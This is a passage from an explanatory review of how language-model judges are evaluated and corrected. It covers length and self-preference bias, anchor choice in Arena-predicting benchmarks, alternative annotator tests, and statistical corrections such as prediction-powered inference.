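Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias is now small under their prompt. But a correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because if better answers on MT-Bench also tend to be longer, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it examined, and warns that a judge's accuracy against human votes can hide such differences. A padding test like the one from 2023 is more informative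 because it changes the length without changing the content.

Language-model judges may also favour explicit reasoning more than people do. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang and colleagues compared 1.17 million real forum answers with answers that language models wrote to reach different levels of popularity. In answers meant to be more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real users' votes were more strongly associated with emotion and memorable expression. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the models were writing answers, not choosing between them.

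Self-preference is harder to measure. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some competing models. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether self-preference existed. GPT-4 was the best of the six models, so its judgements may have reflected strengths in its own answers that voters missed.

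*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes ways to separate a judge's bias toward its own responses from the quality of those responses. On questions with a checkable answer, researchers can count how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a competitor's right one. They can also adjust for response quality. The review also cites evidence that judges favour other models from their own family, so switching to a different model from the same company may not remove the bias. The bias matters less if one model wrote both responses, for example when researchers compare two prompts for the same chatbot.

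### Benchmarks that try to predict Arena

Several automatic benchmarks use an LLM judge to estimate how a model would rank on Arena. In 2024, AlpacaEval's developers reported a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ranking, and Arena-Hard's developers reported almost 0.99. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures with the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version.

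Both benchmarks compare every model with a single opponent, called the anchor. For 22 models and 750 prompts, using one anchor instead of comparing all pairs reduces the number of judgements from 173,250 to about 16,500. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of the 22 models as the anchor, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and calculated Kendall's tau between each resulting ranking and Arena's. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 and averaged 0.48, so the rankings agreed with Arena's on about 74% of the pairs on average.

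Comparing all pairs directly gave a tau of only 0.495, so the anchors don't explain most of the gap between these results and the earlier claims. Part of the gap comes from using different statistics, since the 0.98 for AlpacaEval is a Spearman correlation, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.88 if the scores are normally distributed.

The range of models probably matters more. Early tests included both very weak and very strong chatbots, which are easy to put in order, while the 22 models in the new study are more alike. If a benchmark's random errors are a fifth as large as the spread of the models' true scores, its correlation with those scores is 0.98. If the models are five times closer together and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.71, which corresponds to a tau of 0.50. A benchmark's correlation can therefore be very high across a mix of good and bad models but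 mediocre among the leaders, whose order people most want to know.

The prompts also differ. Arena-Hard contains difficult technical questions and creative writing tasks, while Arena's visitors ask about anything. Arena's ranking changes with style control, so no benchmark can perfectly match both the controlled and uncontrolled rankings.

The choice of anchor still matters. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help to rank the other models. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of comparisons separated two models, compared with 61% for o3 Mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend using a model of middling strength as the anchor. They calculate that detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,012 to 1,372 prompts, depending on the anchor, which is more than the benchmark has. With only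 22 models, small differences in tau between anchors could be due to chance, but o3 was also the worst anchor for reproducing the ranking obtained by comparing all pairs.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a voter

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison than judge-human against human-human agreement. They compare the judge and one person with the same group of other people. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

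1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the person left out.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The margin allows for the cost of hiring people, and is 10 percentage points for crowd workers and 20 for experts.
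5. Repeat this for every person and correct for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

At least one model passed on nine of the ten collections in the paper, all except MT-Bench. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 items and about two votes per item, so leaving out one person usually left a single vote to compare with. The MT-Bench result therefore doesn't show that language-model judges are worse than people at comparing chatbots.

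A judge that passes the test is a good stand-in for a typical voter, but doesn't necessarily have better judgement. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their measure copies the majority vote. If 80% of people prefer A on every item and there are three voters, a judge that always picks A does at least as well as the person left out on 99.2% of items, while the person does at least as well as the judge on 87.2%. With enough items, this judge would pass without reading anything.

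The original test requires the same people to judge all the items, which crowdsourced studies rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human votes on each item, replaces one at random with the language model's vote, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if a bootstrap test rules out, at the 5% level, an increase of 10% or more in disagreement (1 − alpha).

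One study tested 18 models as judges on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-collection combinations (35%) with a standard prompt and in 95 (47%) with each judge's best prompt. On MultiPref, agreement among people (alpha) was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the three voters and fell to 0.12 when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did.

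The test becomes unreliable if people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. The invented example, at 0.17, is slightly below that. When the simulated people formed two groups with different opinions, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. Researchers who care about a minority's preferences have to run the test separately for each group, with at least three votes per item from that group.

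### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Instead of replacing people, researchers can use a small number of human votes to correct a judge's win rate. Both papers on replacement tests cite prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers have the judge compare the systems on many prompts and collect human votes on a random sample of them. The estimate is

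corrected win rate = human rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on all prompts − judge's rate on the sample).

In the invented example, A's human win rate is 64% on 200 prompts, counting items without a winner as half wins. If those prompts are a random sample of 5,000, and a judge gives A 69% on the sample and 70% on all 5,000, the corrected win rate with w = 1 is 65%. The judge's win rate for A is 5 points higher than the human rate on the sample, and the formula subtracts this excess from the judge's 70%, whether the cause is length, self-preference or something else.

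The correction only makes the estimate more precise if the judge's verdicts correlate well enough with the human labels. A weight w below 1 limits the damage from a poor judge, and researchers can estimate the best value from the sample. The human labels alone have a standard error of 3.0 percentage points here. If the judge's verdicts vary as much as the human labels, the corrected estimate has these standard errors:

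| Correlation between judge and human labels | Standard error with w = 1 | Standard error with the best w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.6 | 2.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.8 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

With three votes per item and a kappa of 0.17, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with the human labels at only about 0.6. At that level, adding 5,000 judge verdicts to 200 human-labelled prompts improves precision about as much as labelling another 100 prompts by hand. This may still be worthwhile, since an LLM judge is usually much cheaper than human annotators.

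Another method corrects for the judge's error rates, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests. Suppose the judge picks A on 90% of the items where people prefer A, and on 20% of those where people prefer B. If it picks A on 62% of all items, people must prefer A on (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%, of them. The estimate becomes very uncertain if the two error rates come from few items or if the judge is only slightly better than chance.

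Neither method corrects the verdicts on single items, and both reproduce the preferences of whoever voted on the sample. Researchers also can't reuse a correction for a new pair of chatbots without checking it, because a judge that overrates one system's long answers may not have that bias when both systems give short answers.
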